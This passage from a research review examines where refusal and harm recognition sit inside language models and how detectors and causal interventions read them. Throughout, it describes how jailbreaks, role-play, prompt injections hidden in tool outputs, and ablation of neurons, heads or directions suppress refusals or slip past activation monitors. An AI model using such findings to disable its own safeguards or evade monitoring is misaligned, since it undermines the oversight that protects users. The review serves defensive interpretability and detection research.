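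An intervention near the end of the network can succeed almost by definition. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines models that became less safe after further training on harmless data. Copying the last layer's activations from the safer version restored 96.9% of the margin by which the model preferred refusing to complying. Little follows the last layer except the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, so the patch copied nearly everything that determines the next token. We would therefore expect a figure close to 100% even if the difference between the two versions arose entirely in earlier layers.

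The responsible layers also depend on the behaviour. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) studied models that decline to answer questions about images although they have the visual information to do so. Suppressing refusal had the largest effect in late layers, where it recovered correct answers. This result concerns whether the model outputs an answer it has already computed, not how it detects a dangerous request.

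Studies that count refusals of harmful text requests often point to the middle layers. In the patching experiments by Hu and colleagues described earlier, the activations just after a harmful word had their strongest effect there. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied MLP weights from safety-trained models into their untrained counterparts, and layers 8 to 11 did the most to transfer refusals. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), removing a pattern of activations associated with harm from layer 4 or layer 30 changed the refusal rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points. Removing it from layers between those two had a much larger effect. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the best place to change refusals in the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B was layer 10 of 28. Ganguli and Moraffah, however, found the same model's positive effects in late layers.

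| Study | Intervention | Measurement | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | Skip one layer | Score of the first token | Second or fourth |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Remove a run of layers | Harmful answers | 2–12 |
| Ganguli and Moraffah | Copy activations from a harmless prompt | Similarity of the next token's probabilities | Late, with a negative effect in the last |
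| *Localizing Safety Alignment* | Copy MLP weights | Refusals | 8–11 |
| *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* | Remove a pattern linked to harm | Refusals | Between 4 and 30 |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Copy activations from a safer version | Preference for refusing | Last |
| *When Safety Overrides Vision* | Suppress refusal | Declined image questions | Late |

The middle-layer studies have the most direct measurements, and their agreement is more convincing than any single result because they used several different interventions. But it does not mean that the middle layers work alone. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that a probe recognised harmful requests at layer 16 with an AUC of 0.946, yet changing a single later decision about which layers to run sometimes turned a refusal into a harmful answer. A refusal can therefore depend on many layers, so it may be a mistake to look for a single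 "safety layer".

### Are 1–2% of neurons responsible for safety?

The other well-known claim in *SoK* is that only 1–2% of neurons are critical to safety. "Neuron" here means one of the 4,096 values in Llama-2-7B's residual stream, not a unit inside an MLP block. For each layer, Zhao and colleagues took the logistic regression that supplies the neuron features in their detectors and calculated a z-score for each neuron's weight. They counted a neuron as critical if its score was above 2.5 or below −2.5. This selected 1.88% of the neurons in layer 1 and 0.88% in layer 3.

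In a normal distribution, 1.24% of values lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, or about 51 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The team found 77 and 36. A cut-off of 2 would select 4.6% of a normal distribution, and a cut-off of 3 would select 0.27%. The figure of 1–2% could therefore come almost entirely from the choice of 2.5 as the cut-off.

What z shows depends on how the team calculated it, which the paper does not specify. A z-test normally divides a weight by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain that weight is. But the team had to estimate 4,096 weights from about 1,000 prompts. An ordinary logistic regression with more weights than prompts has no unique solution, so the usual standard errors do not exist. The team may instead have divided each weight's distance from the layer's average weight by the standard deviation of all the weights in the layer. This would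 pick out the largest weights in any layer, even one that had nothing to do with safety. The published weights fit this second method better, because nearly all the selected neurons have weights beyond roughly ±0.18, as they would if a single cut-off applied to the whole layer.

The size of a weight is also an unreliable measure of importance. A neuron with values below 1 needs a much larger weight to influence the regression as much as a neuron whose values run into the hundreds. Researchers usually rescale all the inputs first to correct for this, but the paper does not mention doing so.

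Switching off all the selected neurons raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 47% on Llama-2-7B, 58% on Qwen2.5-7B and 56% on Llama-3.1-8B. There was no comparison with switching off an equal number of random neurons. Random damage seems unlikely to produce so many usable harmful answers, but without this control we cannot tell how much of the increase depends on which neurons were selected.

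Other studies did include the control, and found that small groups of neurons can have a disproportionately large effect on refusals. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), removing 50 selected MLP neurons from Qwen3-4B reduced the gap between the logits for refusing and complying by 64%, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by only 0.2%. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) found that masking selected neurons made attacks far more successful in several languages, while masking random ones had a negligible effect.

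*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which removing between 0.2% and 3% of neurons almost eliminated safe behaviour. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) cites a study that attributed 90% of safety performance to 5% of neurons. These figures don't establish a general percentage, because the studies used different models, definitions of a neuron and selection rules. Some selected neurons that were important for harmful prompts but not for benign ones, which differs from selecting those with the largest weights in a regression.

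Ganguli and Moraffah also conclude that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output, but their measurements do not support this. They patched small blocks of neighbouring neurons and found average effects of around one ten-thousandth, with no significant peak in most models. We would expect this result if many neurons each contributed a little. A few powerful neurons could still exist, since averaging over a layer would hide them.

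Counting the responsible neurons is difficult even with a good selection rule, because some become important only when others are missing. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) searched for safety neurons in several rounds, removing the neurons found in each round before starting the next. In Qwen2.5-VL, which processes both text and images, the first round found 76 neurons, the second 22 and the third 7. Stopping after the first round would have missed 29 of these 105 neurons.

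## Does a model recognise harm separately from refusing it?

Refusing a harmful request may involve two processes, although studies that look for the layers behind refusals usually treat it as one. On this hypothesis, a model first represents the request as harmful and then, through partly different components, produces a refusal. A jailbreak that disrupted only the second step could make the model comply while its activations still represented the request as harmful, so a detector that read those activations could still raise a warning. If the jailbreak disrupted the first step instead, the detector would miss the harmful request too.

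### The refusal direction

The hypothesis developed from a finding about refusal alone. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models. For a given layer and token position, they averaged the residual stream over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

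r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

If the stream had only two values per position, and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), r would be (4, 0). Only a prompt's first value would then show how far it lay towards the harmful group. The team calculated r for every layer and each template token after the user's message, then used a separate set of prompts to choose the version with the strongest effect on refusals.

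Adding r to one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the part of the stream that lay along r made the models comply with many harmful requests they had previously refused.

These experiments show that r influences refusal, but not what r represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and accepted nearly all the harmless ones, so r could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Even so, r is useful for detection. For instance, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a detector that looks for unusual patterns in how closely each layer's activations align with r.

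### Harm at one token, refusal at another

To separate recognising harm from refusing it, researchers need cases in which a model accepts a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), a team from Northeastern and Stanford universities, collected both kinds for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. None of the instructions used a jailbreak.

At the last token of the instruction, the activations for accepted harmful instructions resembled those for refused harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, they instead resembled those for accepted harmless instructions. The activations therefore grouped by harm at the first position and by the model's decision at the second. Zhao, Huang and colleagues calculated a harm direction at the first position. They report that in Llama-2 its cosine similarity with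 the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the team needed a test in which harm and refusal would produce different answers. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

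The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction than the cake example, where an unchanged "No" could mean that the added direction had no effect. When asked about the bomb, the model denied an obvious danger because of the added direction, which a representation of harm should not cause. The direction seems to promote negative words whatever they mean in context. In a LessWrong post with the same title, the team acknowledged that the direction may elicit refusal words rather than a considered decision not to answer.

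A model may also have some representation of harm before it learns to refuse. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* reports that harm directions from late in a model's initial training on general text could steer the finished chat model, though only modestly. Directions from later training stages were much more effective.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the model's activations at the last token of the instruction. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasive jailbreaks that had succeeded against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harm signal stayed largely the same after further training made a model accept harmful requests. But harm directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did, so a detector trained on requests about weapons might do worse on fraud.

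### Some attacks hide the harm as well

Latent Guard can work only if the harm signal survives the attack. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that this depends on the attack. They measured both signals at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of successful jailbreak:

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
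| DAN (assigns the model a persona) | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR (rewrites the request automatically) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack (disguises the request as code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A detector that looked for harm only in the prompt would probably catch DAN and miss the other two. PAIR also fits poorly with the two-step hypothesis, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. Activity along the refusal direction at one layer evidently does not determine what the model will do.

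The right-hand column suggests that a detector should keep running while the model answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. But they calculated the harm direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with benign ones, so that direction may only reflect what the text is about. They also measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they would at a typical token. Neither point matters much to an operator who wants to stop a harmful answer, although the model will already have begun writing the answer by the time the detector catches it.

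In the same model, the harm and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and differed most between layers 20 and 28. A detector that uses only the middle layers may therefore find a strong signal without showing whether it represents harm or refusal.

Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both directions together, which cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of about 4.7. This fits their explanation, but the training also included examples of explicit refusals, which could account for some of the improvement.

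Monitoring a model's harm representation can work better than using it to restore refusals. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested both on Qwen2.5-1.5B under prefilling attacks. The monitor caught every attacked harmful prompt without a false alarm. Adding the harm direction to the activations restored refusals for 71% to 83% of harmful prompts at the best settings, but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of benign ones.

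### Attention heads that stay active

Harm and refusal signals are sums of contributions from many components, and an attack may not affect them all equally. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction at the end of the instruction. They compared harmful requests that a model refused with successful jailbreak versions of the same requests. Roughly 10,000 attacks yielded only 378 usable pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B.

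In Llama-3-8B, 21 attention heads contributed less under attack, mostly in the first four layers, and 17 contributed more, mostly in layers 5 to 12. Suppressing eight of the weakened heads made the model comply with 95% of plain harmful requests, while suppressing 21 random heads raised compliance to only 4%. Weakening a few early heads is therefore enough to prevent most refusals, though real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

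Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the model's safety signals without erasing them, though the signals do weaken. Average activation in the middle layers of Llama-2 fell from 0.397 for plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack. Removing the strengthened heads lowered it to 0.181, so most of the remaining activation came from other components.

It is also uncertain whether the strengthened heads respond to harm. When the team traced each head's activity back to individual tokens, the words of the harmful request affected the early and later heads similarly, but the wording of the attack suppressed the early heads and activated the later ones. The later heads may therefore be recognising manipulative or unusual text. That would still help to detect jailbreaks, but it could cause false alarms when a harmless request is worded like an attack.

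The team's detector uses a broader set of components that distinguish harmful from benign prompts, and needs no training beyond choosing them. With Llama-3-8B, it had an average F1 of 0.888 on ten datasets, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a trained safety classifier. Using the model's own refusals to flag harmful prompts gave 0.797. The detector scored only 0.752 with Llama-2-7B, so its performance depends on the model.

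### Role-play around matched requests

Putting a harmless request inside the same jailbreak would help separate the effect of harm from the effect of the attack's wording. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) did this with 920 harmful requests and four role-play settings, pairing each request with a benign one that kept its topic, grammar and output format. Across four models, refusal rates for the harmful requests fell from 41% to 99% without role-play to between 0% and 10% with it.

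The team calculated the average difference between harmful and benign activations, once for the plain requests (r) and once for the same requests inside the role-play (δ). They then measured how much of the original difference remained:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r).

The dot means multiplying matching values and adding the results. If r is (4, 0) and δ is (3, 1), ρ is 12/16, or 0.75, so three quarters of the original difference remains. If δ is (0.4, 1), ρ is 0.10.

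When role-play turned refusals into other responses, ρ in the later layers of three models was between 0.75 and 0.80 over the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the template tokens just before the answer. The difference between harmful and benign requests was largely intact over the request but mostly gone by the start of the answer.

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a jailbreak can succeed without hiding the harm, since the role-play text was identical in both groups. One weakness is that, for Llama and Qwen, the plain prompts included a standard system message that the role-play prompts lacked. Gemma had no such difference and showed the same pattern, with values of 0.80 and 0.11. The results are also group averages, so scores for individual harmful and benign prompts might still overlap too much for a detector to separate them.

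When the model still refused inside the role-play, ρ just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30, higher than for the successful attacks but far below 1. Most of the weakening therefore came with the role-play, whether or not the attack succeeded. A detector that reads only the final tokens would have a weak signal in both cases.

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested whether these late activations affect the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with the outputs from prompts without the fictional scenario. On requests set aside for testing, harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points. Copying in the opposite direction raised it by only 20 points, so these heads are probably one of several routes by which the scenario affects refusal.

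Restoring refusals again made the models refuse more harmless requests. A broader intervention, which shifted the activations away from the scenario's average effect, raised these refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

### One direction or many features?

Two studies use sparse autoencoders to break the refusal signal into separate features. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for small sets of features whose removal turned refusals into harmful answers. They succeeded on 70% of 861 harmful prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and 33% with Gemma-2-2B. Removing random active features instead worked on none of the prompts with Llama and five with Gemma.

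Across all prompts, these sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. The difference may reflect the limits of the search rather than simpler refusal in Llama. The team considered up to 200 candidates per layer in Gemma and apparently only ten in Llama, where removing features soon produced meaningless text. They excluded layers 1 and 2, and Llama's refusal direction came from layer 13, so ten candidates from each of layers 3 to 13 would give exactly the 110 features found.

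The search also found features that mattered despite being inactive. In Llama, 77 of the 110 features had a value of zero on the prompts for which the search had selected them. But when the team removed only the active features, the intervention worked on 372 prompts, down from about 600. Prakash and colleagues infer that the inactive features are backups that switch on when others are removed.

These backups probably do not recognise harm. About 74% of them became active on system tokens, nearly always on the marker at the start of the text. Activations at that marker cannot depend on the request, which comes later. The backups may help keep the model's general computation stable. They would also be inactive for a detector that reads an unmodified run.

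Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, asked the narrower question of why a particular jailbreak worked. Their method, LOCA, starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that succeeds. It copies the value of one feature at one token from the refused run into the jailbreak run. It chooses the feature and token that it estimates will bring the prediction for the first output token closest to the refusal, then recalculates and chooses another.

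On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored the first token of the refusal after about six changes on average, while two earlier methods often failed after 20. LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's message in layer 3, but mainly template tokens and punctuation by layer 15. This agrees with the role-play and Latent Guard results that information about the request gradually moves towards the end of the prompt.

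In one example, an AutoDAN jailbreak asked for help acquiring firearms illegally, and two changes in layer 11 were enough to make the model refuse. The first strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the second weakened one that responds to harmless requests for code. The jailbreak had apparently reduced a signal of harm and added a signal of harmlessness. Explanations in earlier layers were harder to interpret. In layer 3, the last of five changes strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, yet the model began to refuse. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misunderstood the feature.

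A restored first token does not guarantee a refusal, since a compliant answer can also begin with "I". LOCA also needs the refused version of the request, which an operator does not have when a jailbreak arrives. It can therefore help investigators explain an attack but cannot detect one by itself.

These results limit, but do not refute, the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. If a hundred features each add a little to the same direction, removing that direction removes all their contributions at once, while different jailbreaks can suppress different features. But PAIR succeeded while the refusal signal was present, which is harder to reconcile with one decisive direction. Kumar and Ahuja also cite work that controlled refusals better with several directions than with one.

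### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injections raise a similar question about authority instead of harm. An email might contain a command to delete a database when the user has only asked for a summary. The same command would be legitimate if the user gave it. To resist the attack, a model has to treat the email as data, not as an instruction.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) first tested whether a model's activations distinguish commands it has been told to carry out from commands it has been told to summarise. They placed 60 commands in prompts of both kinds, with and without quotation marks. In the strictest test, they trained a probe on prompts where quotation marks went with one task, then tested it on prompts where they went with the other. The probe still had an AUC of 0.924 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only features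 such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508, no better than chance.

The team then looked for the layers where changing this signal would affect the model's actions. They used 100 pairs of requests. In each pair, one request called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. At the last token before the model chose a tool, they copied activations from one run into the other. They copied either the whole state, only its component along the role direction (the average difference between instructions and data), or everything except that component. The table shows how often Qwen switched tools.

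| Layer | Role component | Everything else | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 82% | 4% | 100% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% | 100% |
| 22 | 98% | 7% | 100% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that a probe can read the role in earlier layers than those where intervening along the same direction changes the action. But both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so they had the same role. If copying the "role" component switched the tool, that component must also have carried information about which tool to use. The table shows where the choice of tool becomes sensitive to this direction, not where the model determines whether to obey a piece of data.

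Tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, address that decision more directly. At layers 4 and 8, the role direction could not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Its AUC was 0.82 at layer 12 and 0.84 at layer 24, lower than the probe's score for distinguishing instructions from data. Detecting that a command is in the wrong place seems easier than predicting whether the model will follow it.

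In another experiment, on 96 AgentDojo runs with Qwen, the injected command succeeded 84% of the time. Pushing activations back towards their normal range lowered this to 31% when done at the last token before the action and to 28% when done over the injected text. Changing a random token had almost no effect. Although intervening worked about equally well at the first two positions, a probe performed better just before the action (AUC 0.97) than over the injected text (AUC 0.84).

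The intervention was less reliable in longer tasks. From the third step onwards, changing one token at layer 24 still let 84% of attacks succeed, compared with 39% at layer 20. Changing the whole tool output worked better, perhaps because changing only one token let the model read the command again from other positions.

Directions learned from one source of data also worked poorly on others. One learned from artificial tool outputs lowered the success rate of attacks through those outputs from 85% to 15%, but barely affected attacks through Slack messages or stored memories. The general role direction also did not help on Slack. A direction learned from successful and failed Slack attacks lowered the success rate from about 35% to 21%. On Llama, a fixed direction did not help at all against attackers who adapted to the defence.

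### Where and when to read

The jailbreak studies disagree most about whether harm signals survive an attack, partly because they measure different things. The "harmful features" in the study of attention heads are contributions to the refusal direction. Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal separately, and found that PAIR suppresses only one of them. A harm signal that survives in one study may therefore be what another study would call a refusal signal. The attacks also differ in whether they state the request openly, as role-play does, or disguise it, as CodeAttack does.

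The results agree better on which token positions matter. Several suggest that harm is easiest to detect in the tokens of the request, and that the model's decision forms in the tokens just before the answer. But the researchers in the role-play experiments knew which tokens made up the request, while an operator who receives a long prompt doesn't. A practical detector therefore has to read every token and keep the strongest local signals, as SALO and Google's probes do.

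LLMScan's layer scan has a related weakness because it measures effects on the first token of the answer. If an attack leaves the harm signal intact but stops it from influencing that token, the scan may miss evidence that a probe could read earlier in the prompt. When an attack hides the harm in the prompt, a detector also has to monitor the answer. For agents, Yu and colleagues' results support reading the harm signal again just before every tool call, when a warning can still prevent the action.

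## When does an intervention give a misleading answer?

Causal studies and causal scans both assume that if changing part of a model alters the output, the size of the alteration reflects what that part normally does. Researchers have found several ways this assumption can fail. Most of the basic results are from 2023 and 2024 and come from older, smaller models, but later work has found related problems in newer ones.

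### States that no prompt produces

An intervention can put a model into a state that no text would produce. Training never exposed the later layers to such states, so their response may reveal little about how the model normally works.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that copying individual values between runs will eventually produce activations outside the natural distribution. Suppose a layer has only two values, and its natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. The team also tested three common kinds of intervention on real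 models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Some of these departures are harmless, because changes in that direction don't affect the next step of the computation. Others activate what the team calls a hidden pathway. Their toy network sorts inputs into classes A and B with three units, the third of which is inactive for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input makes the network classify it as A. But for one of the two B inputs, that answer comes entirely from the third unit. The experiment then seems to confirm how the network recognises A, even though it used a route that the network never normally uses. Average values are not automatically safe either, since the same network does not classify the average of the two natural A states as A.

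LLMScan's token scan mostly avoids this problem, because a prompt with a hyphen in it is still a prompt that someone could type. Skipping a layer, however, may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. In an extreme example, Llama-2-7B printed strings of zeros when its second layer was skipped.

Grant and colleagues argue that the harm from these departures depends on what a researcher wants to claim, so they do not conclude that interventions are invalid. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they reduced the departures by adding a penalty that keeps patched states close to natural ones, and the patches worked as well as before. The penalty lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it. Grant and colleagues also recommend testing each intervention in many contexts, because a change that looks harmless in one context can alter the answer in another.

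### When either of two parts is enough

Other components can hide the effect of removing one. Suppose components A and B each output 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. One network refuses if either component outputs 1, and another refuses only if both do. The score is 10 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

| Run | A | B | Either is enough | Both must be active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
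| Harmful request, remove A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmful request, remove B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmful request, remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless request, copy A from the harmful run | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the first network, removing A or B alone has no effect, while removing both has the full effect of 10. A scan that removes one part at a time would therefore miss both. Copying A into the harmless run reveals its role. In the second network, removing either A or B has the full effect, but copying A alone has none.

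Compensation in real models is usually partial. McGrath and colleagues measured it in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output from other prompts, then compared the fall in the answer's logit with the layer's direct contribution to it. When they replaced attention outputs in the middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. A layer that directly added 5 to the logit would therefore seem to add only 1.5. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and some later MLP blocks that normally lower the leading token's logit lowered it less.

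*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that models also compensate when a single attention head is removed, across several model families and on ordinary text. The amount of compensation varied too much from token to token for a standard correction to work. Removing a helpful head sometimes even raised the logit of the correct token.

Part of this repair comes from rescaling. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger. If the right token has a logit of 20 and a head contributes 0.5 of it, removing the head should leave 19.5. If the rescaling then raises what remains by 2%, the result is 19.89, and the head seems to contribute only 0.11. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling accounts for 30%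 of the repair. Setting a head's output to zero can disturb the rescaling more than replacing it with an average or a value from another text. Layer skipping sets a whole layer's updates to zero, so it is probably vulnerable to the same distortion.

In newer models, the measured effect of skipping layer 10 may also include a change in layer 11's behaviour. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, layers tend to undo part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' updates averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Doubling one layer's update made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the update was removed, the next layer sometimes added something similar to what was missing, especially early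 in the network.

These corrections were also more common at line breaks, numbers and punctuation, and the number per token rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding context. A Llama 3 chat prompt normally ends with line breaks, and the layer scan measures its effects at that final position. Layer effects could therefore vary with the length of a prompt even when its meaning stays the same.

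Rushing and Nanda's best defence of removal experiments is that a few components matter far more than the rest, so losing even a large fraction of the measured effect rarely changes which components rank highest. This defence is weaker for borderline cases and fails where compensation is complete. The search for safety neurons in Qwen2.5-VL, for example, would have missed some if it had stopped after one round.

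### The subspace illusion

Researchers often patch a single direction in a layer's activations instead of the whole layer, replacing only the activations' component along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can have the expected effect even if the model does not normally use that direction.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value is disconnected, because nothing later uses it. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

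Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in a value from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two values. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected value and moved half of it into the dormant value. We would expect the same output from patching the direction that carries x.

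The team found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Given text such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model normally predicts "Mary". The team used an optimisation method to look for a direction that represents the order of the two names, then patched in that direction's value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. A successful patch narrows the gap between the two names' logits. If the gap falls by more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

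| Patch | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% |
| Direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP block had a large effect, although patching the entire block slightly widened the gap. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, as would be expected from the illusion. The residual stream direction passed the same test, so patching a direction can also give a sound result.

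Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the MLP patch had changed only 4.2% of the model's predictions, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that closes nearly half the gap is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

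Wu and colleagues also argued that the test can reject a sound direction. In the toy network, they removed the disconnected part of the direction that carries x, and the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5. But they used the shortened direction left after the removal. Restoring it to full length, as the usual patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated this way, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions here, which supports the team's doubts about it, though not for the reason they gave.

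The two sides disagree partly about whether "illusion" is the right word. Grant and colleagues later pointed out that a dormant direction by definition does not vary across natural inputs, so activating it is another way of putting the model into an unnatural state. This problem mainly concerns studies that choose a direction for its effect on the output, whereas LLMScan skips whole layers and does not search for directions. Researchers computed the refusal and role directions from differences between averages and tested them in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

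### Noise, swaps and scores

Two studies can patch the same component and reach different conclusions because they corrupted the prompt differently. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding random noise to the prompt's subject, as in the original causal tracing, with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16. The peak was far less distinct with swaps, and the highest effect with noise was two to five times as large. Some of the evidence that these layers recall facts therefore depends on using noise.

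Noise also made one attention head in GPT-2 Small appear to hurt performance on the sentences about Mary and John. That head normally helps by detecting the repeated name, but the noise largely prevented this. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps because they use ordinary text for both prompts. They don't dismiss every result based on noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise did.

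The choice of score can also make the answer misleading. If corruption has lowered the probability of the right answer to 0.1%, a component that works against this answer can lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a study that measures probabilities may miss that component. Casper's results may have been affected by the opposite problem, probabilities too close to 1. Zhang and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between two logits. When there is no obvious second token, researchers can subtract the average of all the logits from the first token's logit, as McGrath and colleagues did. This would also stop LLMScan's layer scan from showing an effect when every logit rises equally.

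Interventions on early layers need particular caution. Zhang and Nanda note that GPT-2's first MLP block has a large influence on the output whatever the task. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had large effects even though those layers contributed almost nothing directly to the answer's logit. Anyone who attributes refusals to early layers has to show that removing those layers affects refusals more than it affects other answers.

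### Tracing a fact and changing it

The layer where causal tracing locates a fact is not necessarily the best layer to edit. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit with ROME, their method for replacing a fact by changing the weights of one MLP block. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this choice on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there.

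The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). The average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But the results were similar with other editing methods, models and measures of success.

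Tracing did help predict whether an edit would succeed in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Even in that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Makelov and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why an edit like ROME's can work in a layer that does not store the fact. They show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to patching one direction, so it can work by activating a dormant pathway in that layer.

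Later work on safety also found a difference between where a behaviour is located and where it can be controlled. In Llama-2-7B, pushing the residual stream in the late layers overcame refusals that removing those layers did not. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which how easily a feature could be interpreted only weakly predicted how useful it was for steering a model. The success of a defence that changes layer 20 is therefore poor evidence that the misbehaviour begins there.

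### Why a detector can work with the wrong explanation

A detector needs only a response to an intervention that differs reliably between normal and misbehaving cases. Suppose layer 2 produces constants that every answer depends on, and skipping it always lowers the first token's logit to 3. If that logit is normally 15 for refusals and 10 for harmful answers, the layer's effect is 12 for refusals and 7 for harmful answers. A threshold of 9.5 separates them perfectly, although layer 2 has nothing to do with the decision to refuse.

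Compensation can even help a detector. In the network where either A or B is enough for a refusal, removing A normally has no effect. If an attack disables B, removing A has an effect of 10. The scan could then reveal that one safeguard has failed while the model is still refusing.

The rival detector from Melo and colleagues still worked overall with random noise, which shows that detection can work without a causal explanation. A detector's accuracy therefore doesn't confirm any account of how the model misbehaves. If the wording of the prompts differs between the classes, accuracy may not even show that the detector responds to misbehaviour.

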